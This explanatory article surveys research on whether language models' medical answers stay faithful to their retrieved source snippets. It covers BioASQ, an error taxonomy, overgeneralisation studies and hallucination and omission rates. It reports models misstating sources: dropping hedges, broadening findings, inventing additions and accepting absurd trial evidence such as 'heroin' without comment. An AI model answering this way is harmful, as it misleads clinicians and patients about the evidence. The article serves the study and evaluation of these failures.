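# Checking whether language models' medical answers are faithful to their sources

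## What it means for a medical answer to be faithful to its source

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. It can answer many medical questions from those patterns alone, but nobody can trace such an answer to a particular trial or guideline, and it will miss findings that came out after the model was trained. Many medical systems therefore search a collection of papers, guidelines or patient records first, then give the model short passages from it, called snippets, along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An answer is faithful when the supplied snippets support everything in it.

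A model given good snippets can still produce an unfaithful answer by filling gaps from its training or misstating what the snippets say. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about retrieval systems generally. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of such systems in health care and found that only 41 (26%) had evaluated whether the answers stuck to the retrieved evidence.

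### From question to cited answer

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design of retrieval-augmented generation. Developers choose the documents, cut them into passages and turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from the question and passages together, often with citations.

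The system that Košprdić and colleagues built follows this plan with some additions. It searches about 25.5 million abstracts from PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers, by keyword as well as by vector. The ten best matches go to a small language model that the team trained to put a PubMed number after each factual claim. A separate component then compares each claim with the abstract it cites. The standard design lacks this last step, so readers have to make the comparison themselves.

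An answer can go wrong at any of these stages, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone. Kim and colleagues therefore had 18 medical experts judge separately whether the retrieved passages were relevant, whether the model used the relevant ones, and whether the finished statements were true and complete. If the search misses the right trial, an answer can be completely faithful to the retrieved passages and still be unhelpful.

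### BioASQ, a public version of the task

BioASQ is a biomedical question-answering competition that has run every year since 2012. It is a useful example because human experts pick the snippets that serve as evidence. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 teams entered the main question-answering task that year, which had 280 new test questions. In one phase, the systems search PubMed themselves. In another, Phase B, they receive the experts' snippets, on average between 7 and 12 per question depending on the batch. Because this evidence is already good, Phase B comes close to testing faithfulness alone.

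BioASQ's *Task 14B Guidelines* divide the questions into four types, and the type decides the form of the "exact" answer.

| Question type | Example | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites? | "Yes" or "no" |
| Factoid | Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis? | Up to five names, numbers or short phrases, best guess first |
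| List | Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors? | Up to 100 short entries |
| Summary | What is the treatment of infectious mononucleosis? | None |

For every type of question, a system may also write an "ideal" answer, a single paragraph of at most 200 words like the one an expert would write. Hedges and details about the patient group get lost in this paragraph, which has room for them. An exact answer such as "yes" can hardly distort them because it is too short to include them.

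In *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023), an expert writes a question from their own field, searches PubMed, selects enough articles to answer it, and marks every passage, or snippet, that answers the question fully or in part. Each snippet is one or more whole, consecutive sentences. If two snippets carry the same information, the expert marks both. The expert then writes the answers and must base them on the snippets, not on personal experience, but is welcome to rephrase, shorten and combine the snippets.

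BioASQ has a looser rule for the competing systems, which can use any other resource in Phase B alongside the supplied snippets. The judges can therefore accept an answer that goes well beyond the evidence the system was given.

The same answer can be faithful to one set of source snippets and unfaithful to another. In BioASQ's published sample record, the question is whether rheumatoid arthritis is more common in men or women, and the exact answer is "Women". The one snippet shown gives a male-to-female ratio of 1:3, which supports that answer. The ideal answer adds that women have a more aggressive disease and a poorer long-term outcome, but the snippet includes only a general remark that gender influences the expression and clinical course of the disease, without indicating whether women or men fare worse. Support for the added claim would have to come from other snippets attached to the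 question.

### Faithful is not the same as correct

An answer is correct when it is true according to current medical knowledge, whether or not the snippets contain it. *SCOPE* (2025) similarly defines factual text as agreeing with the outside world and faithful text as agreeing with the input, so a true statement can still be unfaithful if it distorts or adds to the input. The paper's medical example is transcription, where the output has to match the patient's record.

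The distinction between faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy goes back at least to work on news summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark every stretch of a machine-written summary that the article did not support, and also asked how much of that material was true. One summary in the paper correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentions the year.

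Crossing the two properties gives four cases.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Snippet: rheumatoid arthritis has a male-to-female ratio of 1:3. Answer: "Rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women." | Snippet: a trial report in which researchers have replaced the real drug's name with "heroin". Answer: "Heroin improved the patients' outcomes." |
| Unfaithful | Snippet: rheumatoid arthritis has a male-to-female ratio of 1:3. Answer: "Methotrexate is a standard treatment for rheumatoid arthritis." | Snippet: the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Answer: "The agency rejected the vaccine." |

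The Ebola case comes from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), which also warns that researchers' terms for these errors overlap and are not yet settled. The heroin case is based on an experiment in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), in which Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues replaced the treatment in real trial evidence with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, a household object or a toxic substance. The nine models they tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both since replaced by newer models), mostly answered as if the evidence were sound.

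Why care about faithfulness, then, if patients need correct answers? Mainly because it is easier to check. Judging whether an answer is correct takes medical knowledge, while judging whether it is faithful takes the snippets and some careful reading. And the two are connected: if the snippets are true and the answer follows from them, the answer is true as well. A faithful answer is false only when something in the snippets is false or out of date. (It can also leave out something important, which is a separate defect.)

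People disagree about true additions, like the methotrexate sentence. Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing them in summaries if they are factual and improve the summary. BioASQ's instructions to its experts suggest leaving them out. The stricter rule seems right for medical answers, because a reader who opens the citation behind the methotrexate sentence will find nothing about methotrexate, and cannot tell a true addition from a false one without researching the question again. In the 2020 experiment, more than 90% of the added material was wrong. Those systems were far weaker than current ones, so the figure can't be used to estimate today's rate, but readers have the same difficulty as long as some additions are false.

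The heroin case supports the opposite view, and Mo and colleagues suggest that models now accept their context too readily. They do not prescribe a remedy, but an answer could report the trial as written and then add that the evidence looks wrong, clearly marking this comment as coming from outside the snippets.

"Faithful" has a second meaning in AI research. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses it to describe an explanation or citation that matches what led the model to its answer. If a model writes a sentence from memory and then attaches a snippet that happens to support it, the citation is unfaithful in this second sense. The sentence is still faithful to the snippet, because judging that only requires comparing the two texts.

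### A worked example

The snippet and the answer below are both fictitious, and so is drug X.

> **Snippet:** In a randomised trial of 412 adults aged 65 or over with atrial fibrillation, drug X 5 mg twice daily may have reduced stroke compared with warfarin (4 of 206 v 7 of 206 at 12 months); people with severe kidney disease were excluded.
>
> **Answer:** Drug X 5 mg once daily prevents stroke in people with atrial fibrillation and is safe in kidney disease.

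Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and warfarin is an older drug that lowers that risk. The answer looks like a fair summary on a quick reading, but it is worth comparing with its source word by word.

A claim is one checkable statement in an answer, and a sentence may contain several. An entity is a named item such as a drug, disease, gene, test or dose. A qualifier is wording that limits a claim, such as a hedge ("may"), a population, a dose, a comparator, a time span or an exclusion.

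A snippet entails a claim when anyone who accepts the snippet must accept the claim. Computer scientists often use a looser definition, in which an ordinary reader of the snippet would conclude that the claim is most likely true. Under either definition, a snippet can entail a claim without the claim entailing the snippet. A male-to-female ratio of 1:3 entails that rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women, but "more common in women" does not entail that ratio. Košprdić and colleagues label each claim as entailed by its source, contradicted by it or unrelated to it.

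The snippet entails neither of the fictitious answer's two claims. The claim about stroke changes the dose from twice daily to once daily. It also replaces "may have reduced" with "prevents", although four people on drug X had strokes. The two groups differed by only three people, which could easily be due to chance. The claim also omits the comparison with warfarin, the age limit and the 12-month span, so it applies a tentative result about older adults to everyone with the condition.

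The claim about kidney disease is an unsupported addition, meaning a detail that the cited snippet does not contain. The trial excluded people with severe kidney disease, so it has no results for them, and the snippet contains no safety results for anyone. But the snippet does not contradict the claim either, and Drug X might be safe for people with kidney disease.

That last point affects scoring. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a tool for checking biomedical answers, computes

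faithfulness = number of entailed claims ÷ number of all claims

and, separately, a hallucination rate that counts only contradicted claims. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar idea of faithfulness in two general evaluation tools, RAGAS and DeepEval. The worked answer scores 0 out of 2 for faithfulness. But a checker that labels the kidney claim "unrelated" will leave it out of the hallucination rate, and of the two claims it is probably the more dangerous one to act on.

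A faithful answer might read: "In one trial of adults aged 65 or over with atrial fibrillation, drug X 5 mg twice daily may have reduced stroke over 12 months compared with warfarin. The trial excluded people with severe kidney disease." If the question was whether drug X is safe in kidney disease, the model should abstain, which means declining to answer because the snippets do not provide enough evidence.

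BioASQ's main task gives systems little reason to abstain. Krithara and colleagues explain that its experts avoid controversial questions and discard those that the literature cannot answer adequately. A reply such as "no answer" in place of the ideal paragraph gets zero on all four of the judges' scores. Real users' questions, however, may have no answer in the snippets. A smaller BioASQ task, Synergy, is closer to real use. Its experts ask about developing topics without knowing whether an answer exists yet, look at what the systems retrieve, and mark a question as ready only when the evidence is sufficient.

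### Where a rule can act

An obvious response to errors like these is to give the system explicit rules, but "rule-augmented" has no single settled meaning. In *RuAG* (2024), the rules are logical patterns that a program learns from data, translates into ordinary sentences and adds to the model's instructions. *RuleRAG* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extracts rules from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and uses them to guide both the search and the answer. *RuleAlign* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to follow diagnostic rules in conversations with patients. All of these rules concern how the world works or how a doctor proceeds.

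Rules about the answer itself are more useful for faithfulness. In this sense, a rule-augmented model is one whose answers are governed by explicit rules. These rules can be included in the model's instructions, limit the form of its output, or be used to check the answer after it is written. *From Voting to Agent Collaboration* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a BioASQ entry that uses all three methods with commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

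For list questions, Roh and colleagues instruct the model to "ground your answer ONLY in the provided snippets". An instruction can express nearly anything, including rules about meaning, such as "keep every hedge". But it can't guarantee compliance, because it only changes how likely different outputs are. The model can still write "once daily".

Software can guarantee some features of a model's output by restricting what the model can return. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* ensures that a reply fits the developer's template, with every required field present and only permitted values in fields that have a fixed list. Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees that each citation points to a real place in the supplied documents, although Anthropic tells developers who use it to extract fields to check for themselves that each field has a value and a citation. Neither feature guarantees that the answer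 matches the meaning of the source. A template with a field for dosing frequency would accept "once daily" even if the source had "twice daily", and a valid citation could link the claim that drug X is safe in kidney disease to a passage about excluded patients.

A rule about form can even do harm if it permits only "yes" and "no", because the model then cannot abstain. Roh and colleagues' system has a component that settles disputed yes/no questions. This component may at first return "none", but the system then rechecks the evidence and tightens the instructions to force a yes or a no. This makes sense in a competition where every question has an answer, but in a clinic it would produce a yes or a no even when the evidence is missing.

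Once the answer is written, a program can compare it with the snippets. A simple matching rule can guarantee that every drug name and number in an approved answer also occurs in a snippet. It would catch "once daily" if the rule included dosing frequency, but it would pass the kidney claim because "kidney disease" appears in the snippet. Catching that error requires judging entailment, and the programs that do this are usually language models, which make errors of their own. The verification step in Roh and colleagues' list pipeline works this way. The model is instructed to flag entities that appear in neither the snippets nor an earlier summary of the evidence, so the check has the same weakness as any other instruction.

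## The errors to look for and how often they occur

People and models that check medical answers against their snippets need a definite list of errors to look for. The table below lists ten. The examples, including drug X, are fictitious, and each faulty answer contains a single error.

| Error | Source sentence | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A trial found fewer strokes with drug X than with warfarin. | A trial found fewer strokes with drug X than with warfarin, and a Norwegian trial confirmed this. (There was no Norwegian trial.) |
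| Unsupported addition | The trial compared drug X with warfarin. | The trial compared drug X with warfarin, which requires regular blood tests. |
| Wrong entity | Drug X may have reduced stroke. | Drug X may have reduced heart attacks. |
| Changed number or dose | Participants took 5 mg twice daily. | Participants took 5 mg once daily. |
| Lost hedge | Drug X may have reduced stroke. | Drug X reduced stroke. |
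| Widened population | Drug X reduced stroke in adults aged 65 or over. | Drug X reduced stroke in adults. |
| Association turned into cause | In a survey, people who took drug X had fewer falls. | Drug X prevented falls. |
| Dropped comparator | Drug X reduced stroke compared with warfarin. | Drug X reduced stroke. |
| Reversed direction | Four people on drug X and seven on warfarin had strokes. | More people had strokes on drug X than on warfarin. |
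| Omission | Drug X reduced stroke but increased bleeding. | Drug X reduced stroke. |

The unsupported addition in the table is true, since warfarin does require regular blood tests. A faithfulness check still counts it as an error, along with invented facts, which are false as well as unsupported.

The dropped comparator is easy to overlook. Without "compared with warfarin", many readers will assume that the trial compared drug X with no treatment. If the trial had instead found more strokes on drug X than on warfarin, "Drug X increased stroke" would suggest that the drug causes strokes, when it might prevent many of them, but fewer than warfarin does.

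Omission differs from the other nine because everything in the faulty answer follows from the source. The answer in the table would therefore score 1 out of 1 on the faithfulness formula in the previous section. To count omissions, an evaluator has to check separately for what the answer leaves out, starting from the source. The evaluator also has to decide which details matter, since any short answer omits most of its source.

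The worked answer from the previous section was "Drug X 5 mg once daily prevents stroke in people with atrial fibrillation and is safe in kidney disease." This 19-word sentence contains six of the ten errors.

| Wording | Error |
|---|---|
| "once daily" | Changed dose |
| "prevents" | Lost hedge |
| "in people with atrial fibrillation" | Widened population |
| No mention of warfarin | Dropped comparator |
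| No mention of the 12-month span or of the people the trial excluded | Omission |
| "is safe in kidney disease" | Unsupported addition |

The last two errors make each other worse, because the missing exclusion is the one detail that would have given a reader reason to doubt the claim about kidneys. If drug X harms people with kidney disease, that claim is also an invented fact. However, the answer does not turn an association into a cause. A randomised trial assigns people to drugs by chance, so a clear difference in strokes would be good evidence that the drug caused it. The difference in this trial was not clear, so the hedge matters.

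### How often models broaden a finding

Several of these errors make a finding sound broader or more certain than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured this tendency in ten models that have since been replaced by newer ones. They collected 4,900 summaries, of which 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full-length articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half came from multidisciplinary science journals, such as *Nature*. The 100 full-length articles all reported clinical studies.

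Two coders labelled each text, original or summary, as "generalised" if any of its statements of results had at least one of these features:

- It was a generic, meaning a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It was in the present tense ("the drug reduces stroke"), which extends a result beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

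A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them separately. Agreement was good, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce.)

For each model, Peters and Chin-Yee then computed

overgeneralisation = (generalised summaries − generalised originals) ÷ number of originals

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. When the researchers asked LLaMA 3.3 to avoid inaccuracies, 93 of its 100 summaries contained a generalised conclusion, so its score was (93 − 20) ÷ 100 = 73%. The score is a net figure, so a summary that is narrower than its original cancels out one that is broader. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed 3, for a score of 45%.

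The table shows the scores on the medical abstracts for three requests: a plain one, one with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means that no score was reported.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
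| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31% | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| Claude 2 | −1% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |

Newer models often did worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. LLaMA's score rose from 31% to 69% between versions, and ChatGPT-4o scored higher than either of the older GPT models. The Claude models had the lowest scores overall, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, so models learn to write that way.

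Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the models, it raised the odds of such a conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's score rose by 41 percentage points. The researchers speculate that the reason may be an effect known from human psychology, in which people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one more often.

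A simpler explanation is that the request did not name specific errors. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" does not define a change of tense or a missing dose as an inaccuracy. The study also tested only one wording, so it does not show that all cautionary instructions backfire. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which researchers put made-up terms into medical questions. A short safety reminder in the prompt cut the resulting errors nearly in half. That reminder addressed false details in the question, however, and may not reduce the loss of qualifiers.

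Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the lowest setting, than at 0.7. Developers who use a model through its programming interface can often change the temperature, but many public chat sites don't offer this setting.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new research for other doctors. It had covered all 100 of the clinical articles, and its summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles themselves. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times those for the human summaries. Specialists writing for their peers are a demanding standard, though, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices, for example,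 have more reason to exaggerate.

These odds ratios make the differences look larger than the percentages do. LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of about 39, but its summaries contained a generalised conclusion only about four or five times as often as the abstracts did (76% to 93%, depending on the request, compared with 20%).

### Is a broader phrasing really an error?

One could object that this is how people summarise. A summary has to drop details, and "the drug reduces stroke" is a normal way to report that it did so in a trial.

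The study itself contains a good deal of evidence for this objection. By the same criteria, 108 of the 200 original abstracts already contained generalised conclusions. One of the published examples is a change that few doctors would call a mistake. The original reported that bariatric (weight-loss) surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of certain cancers in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated with".

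Verb tense may have determined most of the labels. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the four older models into eight combinations of model and request. In all eight, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. For GPT-4 Turbo with a plain request, both numbers are 41. This makes sense, since generics are in the present tense by definition. But it also means that one of the study's proposals, to make models report results in the past tense, could lower the score without restoring any missing doses or populations.

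However, the *Journal Watch* writers also had to shorten their articles, and they did so without a significant increase in generalised conclusions. Some of the models' summaries also changed much more than the tense. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. This summary left out the dose, the comparator, the time span and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added a claim about safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

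In another example, the original reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The researchers list this as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause matters far more to someone deciding what to do.

The researchers answer this objection by saying that a user who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original, whether or not a broader claim would be justified. That standard is reasonable for summaries but a little strict for question answering, where a doctor asks about a patient today and the present tense comes naturally. A more useful test for medical answers is whether the lost wording could change who gets a treatment, which dose they get, or how much confidence a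 reader puts in the result. The sentence about bariatric surgery passes this test, and the one about dulaglutide fails.

The objection is partly right, and the 73% is not the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor. The share with errors could also be higher than 73%, because none of the three features covers a changed dose or the wrong drug.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses a measure that avoids the problem with tense. The researchers add a possible diagnosis to a patient's record, then have a model summarise the record. The diagnosis is "hardened" if the summary states it as confirmed, "carried" if it remains a possibility, and "dropped" if it disappears or the summary rules it out. Hardening is a clear case of a lost hedge, not normal summarising. In a pilot review, a clinician applied equivalent labels to 24 pairs of summaries by Gemma-4-26B-A4B without seeing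 the automatic evaluator's labels.

### Errors in notes, records and guidelines

Studies of other tasks have found very different rates. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, changing the instructions or the workflow from one experiment to the next. For each note, two doctors from a group of 50 compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

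Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support. The researchers call these hallucinations and divide them into four types:

| Type | Number | Closest errors in the list above |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: information with no basis in the transcript | 82 | Invented fact, unsupported addition |
| Negation: the note denies a clinically relevant fact | 56 | Reversed direction |
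| Contextual: the note mixes unrelated topics | 33 | Wrong entity |
| Causality: the note guesses at a cause | 20 | Association turned into cause |

Omissions were more common than hallucinations. The doctors found 1,712 relevant transcript sentences that the notes had left out, or 3.45% of all transcript sentences. They rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but there were so many more omissions that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

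The average was 1.47%, but results varied widely between experiments. In one, GPT-4 broke the transcript into short facts and wrote the note from those facts. It produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total. Another experiment produced only 3. All the experiments used a temperature of 0, so a low temperature alone does not prevent hallucinations.

Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts. The clinicians' notes contained fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations than the model's. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving. The model they used, GPT-4, is now several generations old.

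More recent models also omit information more often than they invent it. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten models on artificial hospital records and found almost no hallucinated findings in their summaries. But even with the best instructions, the omission rate was 45% to 62% for summaries of a whole patient. It reached 79% for some summaries for a particular specialty.

Models make similar errors when they read scientific papers. Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family 24 papers on whether a particular virus causes breast cancer. The models filled in a 77-item questionnaire about each paper, and the researchers compared their answers with experts' answers. Hallucinations were rare, though more frequent in the two smaller models.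 Leniency was a more typical error. The Gemini models often judged that a paper had met a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer when the experts did not. This error is closer to dropping a hedge than to inventing a fact, so a search for made-up details would miss it. All four models also struggled to spot contradictions within a paper.

Guidelines carry a particular risk because much of their advice is conditional. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three models to turn Chinese diabetes guidelines into a knowledge graph. Each entry in the graph is a triple, which links two entities by a relation, as in "patients with hyperuricaemia – use with caution – diuretics". Hyperuricaemia is a high level of uric acid in the blood. Experts labelled 1,888 triples from a recent edition and sorted the 859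 incorrect ones by type.

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Factual: the passage contradicts or does not support the triple | 500 | 58.2% |
| Entity: wrong, confused or badly delimited entity | 181 | 21.1% |
| Relation: imprecise link between the entities | 93 | 10.8% |
| Conditional advice made unconditional | 57 | 6.6% |
| Direction: the two entities swap roles | 28 | 3.3% |

These are shares of the errors, not error rates. The researchers also stratified their sample instead of drawing it purely at random, so 859 out of 1,888 is not the models' overall error rate either.

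Some errors remove the conditions from advice, so that advice for one stage of a disease or one group of patients becomes advice for everyone. This is a small category, but Hu and colleagues warn that it may carry substantial clinical risk. The triple format makes these errors more likely because it has places for two entities and a relation, but none for a condition. In the hyperuricaemia example, the system needed the original guideline passage to distinguish caution in people with high uric acid from a contraindication in people with gout.

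Agreement between models gave less protection against these subtler errors. Factual errors made up 65.0% of the incorrect triples that only one model produced, but 40.2% of the 82 that all three produced. Imprecise relations rose from 7.3% to 26.8%, and unconditional advice also became more common. The group of 82 is small, but the result suggests that a system that accepts whatever several models agree on will mainly remove inventions and let through more of the subtler errors.

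Tasks that require harder reasoning produce different errors. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on seven tasks. Physicians who audited the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. In the GPT-4 notes, by contrast, guesses about causes made up only about 10% of the hallucinations. Writing a note mostly involves copying what people said, so the model reasons about causes less often.

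In the same study, a model asked to analyse a cancer patient's laboratory results and explain their significance failed to report a markedly raised lactate level, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen. Checking the claims in the answer would not have revealed this omission.

### Why the rates differ so much

The 73% and 1.47% error rates measure different things, so comparing them is little help in judging which models are better. The rates differ partly because the studies count different units. Peters and Chin-Yee count whole summaries, and one present-tense sentence is enough for a summary to count as an error. Asgari and colleagues count the sentences in a note, most of which are easy to get right.

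Converting the second figure shows how much this matters. There were 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, or about four for every ten notes. With roughly 29 sentences per note, and assuming that errors strike sentences independently, the chance that a note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

The true share of notes with errors was probably lower, because the errors were concentrated in certain experiments. Still, "1.5% of sentences" and "up to a third of notes" could describe the same set of documents, and a doctor who signs whole notes will care more about the share of notes. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, also measures failures by document, counting one as a failure if the system leaves even one unsupported sentence unflagged.

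Omission rates depend just as heavily on the denominator. GPT-4's 3.45% is a share of all sentences spoken in the consultation, including small talk. *Synthetic Hospital* measures the share of clinically relevant findings that a summary leaves out, which will be much higher for the same summary. Its models also had to summarize a patient's whole record, while a note covers a single visit.

Studies define "hallucination" differently. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts a response as a hallucination if it contains anything unsupported by the input or anything medically false, so a model that faithfully reports a false statement in its source has hallucinated. The answer about heroin in the previous section would count as an error under this definition, but not in a study of faithfulness alone.

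An error count can also miss errors because of how it defines them. Before scoring their triples, Hu and colleagues merged relations they considered variants of each other, such as "may lead to" and "leads to". This is a sensible way to tidy a database, but it removes the hedge from triples that said "may lead to", and none of the five error types they counted is a lost hedge.

Finally, the measured error rate depends on who labels the sentences. Two clinicians who labelled sentences for *CARE* agreed well on one set of 465, where one marked 28 as hallucinated and the other 32, with 24 in common. On another set of 228, one marked 12 and the other 6, with only 4 in common. When errors are this rare, disagreement over a few doubtful sentences can double the rate.

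Automatic checkers also make errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from European heart guidelines, checks each claim and corrects the faulty ones. An audit found 284 true hallucinations in the first drafts. After correction, 32 final answers (1.7% of the total) still had a genuine error. But only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims the checker rejected were true hallucinations, so counting every rejection as a hallucination would have about doubled the total.

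## Choosing and vetting the snippets

Checks on a finished answer compare it with the snippets, so they can't catch an error that is already in a snippet. Suppose a typing error in the worked example's snippet had changed drug X's dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. A faithful model would repeat the wrong dose, and a program that compares numbers would find no mismatch. Outdated snippets cause the same problem. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a document that recommends a long COVID treatment that newer studies have found ineffective and unsafe for some patients. A snippet can also be true and current but describe different patients from the one in the question.

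Because models learn a lot of medicine in training, they can sometimes detect bad snippets, but not reliably enough to replace vetting.

### Training against the snippet

A model can draw on its training or on the snippets, and the two may disagree. It can then fail in two opposite ways. It may stick to what it learned and ignore good evidence, such as a new trial that overturns an old practice. Or it may drop something it had right and copy bad evidence. Fixing one failure tends to worsen the other, because a model that trusts its snippets more will trust the bad ones more too. (Instructions to obey the context, covered in the next section, shift this balance.)

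Bondarenko and Viehweger (2024), in *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering*, tested for both failures with 1,350 yes/no questions from BioASQ. Four models, all since replaced by newer ones, answered the questions with no snippets, with the experts' snippets, and with false snippets. Each of the four models also rewrote the experts' snippets to support the wrong answer, which produced four sets of false snippets. The last column of the table averages the results over these four sets.

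| Model | No snippets | Correct snippets | False snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 81% | 96% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 95% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 86% | 95% | 20% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72% | 95% | 20% |

Correct snippets almost eliminated the differences between the models. About 5% of the answers were still wrong. In some of these cases, the model may not have used the correct snippet, though it could also have used the snippet and misread it. On 1,050 free-form questions, accuracy with the correct snippets was only 61% to 65%. Another model marked those answers by whether they meant the same as the expert's, so the figure may include some that were true but incomplete.

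With false snippets, the models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were mostly following the snippets. When Llama wrote the false snippets, accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%. However, the models were told to assume that the context was accurate and could answer only "yes" or "no", so the experiment measures how closely they follow instructions as much as how easily false text misleads them.

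### Evidence that no doctor would accept

Mo and colleagues, whose experiment produced the heroin example in the first section, gave models a way to express doubt. The researchers took 203 questions about whether a treatment led to a higher, lower or similar outcome compared with an alternative, along with the trials that answered them. They then used GPT-5-mini to replace each treatment in turn with another medicine, an object, a poison and a made-up word such as "blirbex". The model refused to make three of the poison substitutions, which left 809 altered records.

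Nine models chose from the answers "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain". Without the trial evidence, they chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones, which suggests some caution. When given the evidence, they gave much the same answers whether the treatment was real or a poison.

Mo and colleagues also told the models to question whether the evidence was plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if it looked weak. This helped a little, but no model chose "uncertain" much more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones (the average increase was below 13 percentage points for every model). Telling the models they were experienced clinicians made no difference. A search of 1,600 sampled responses found no refusals.

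The models' written reasoning showed little more awareness. When the evidence was present, up to 80% of responses about toxic substances gave no sign that anything was wrong. Others explained the problem away, including one that described a SIM card as "a type of flat, possibly absorbable" material. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained on medical text, reported that most patients who responded to liver transplantation began to relapse within a week or so of stopping the treatment, even though a transplant is not a treatment that patients can stop.

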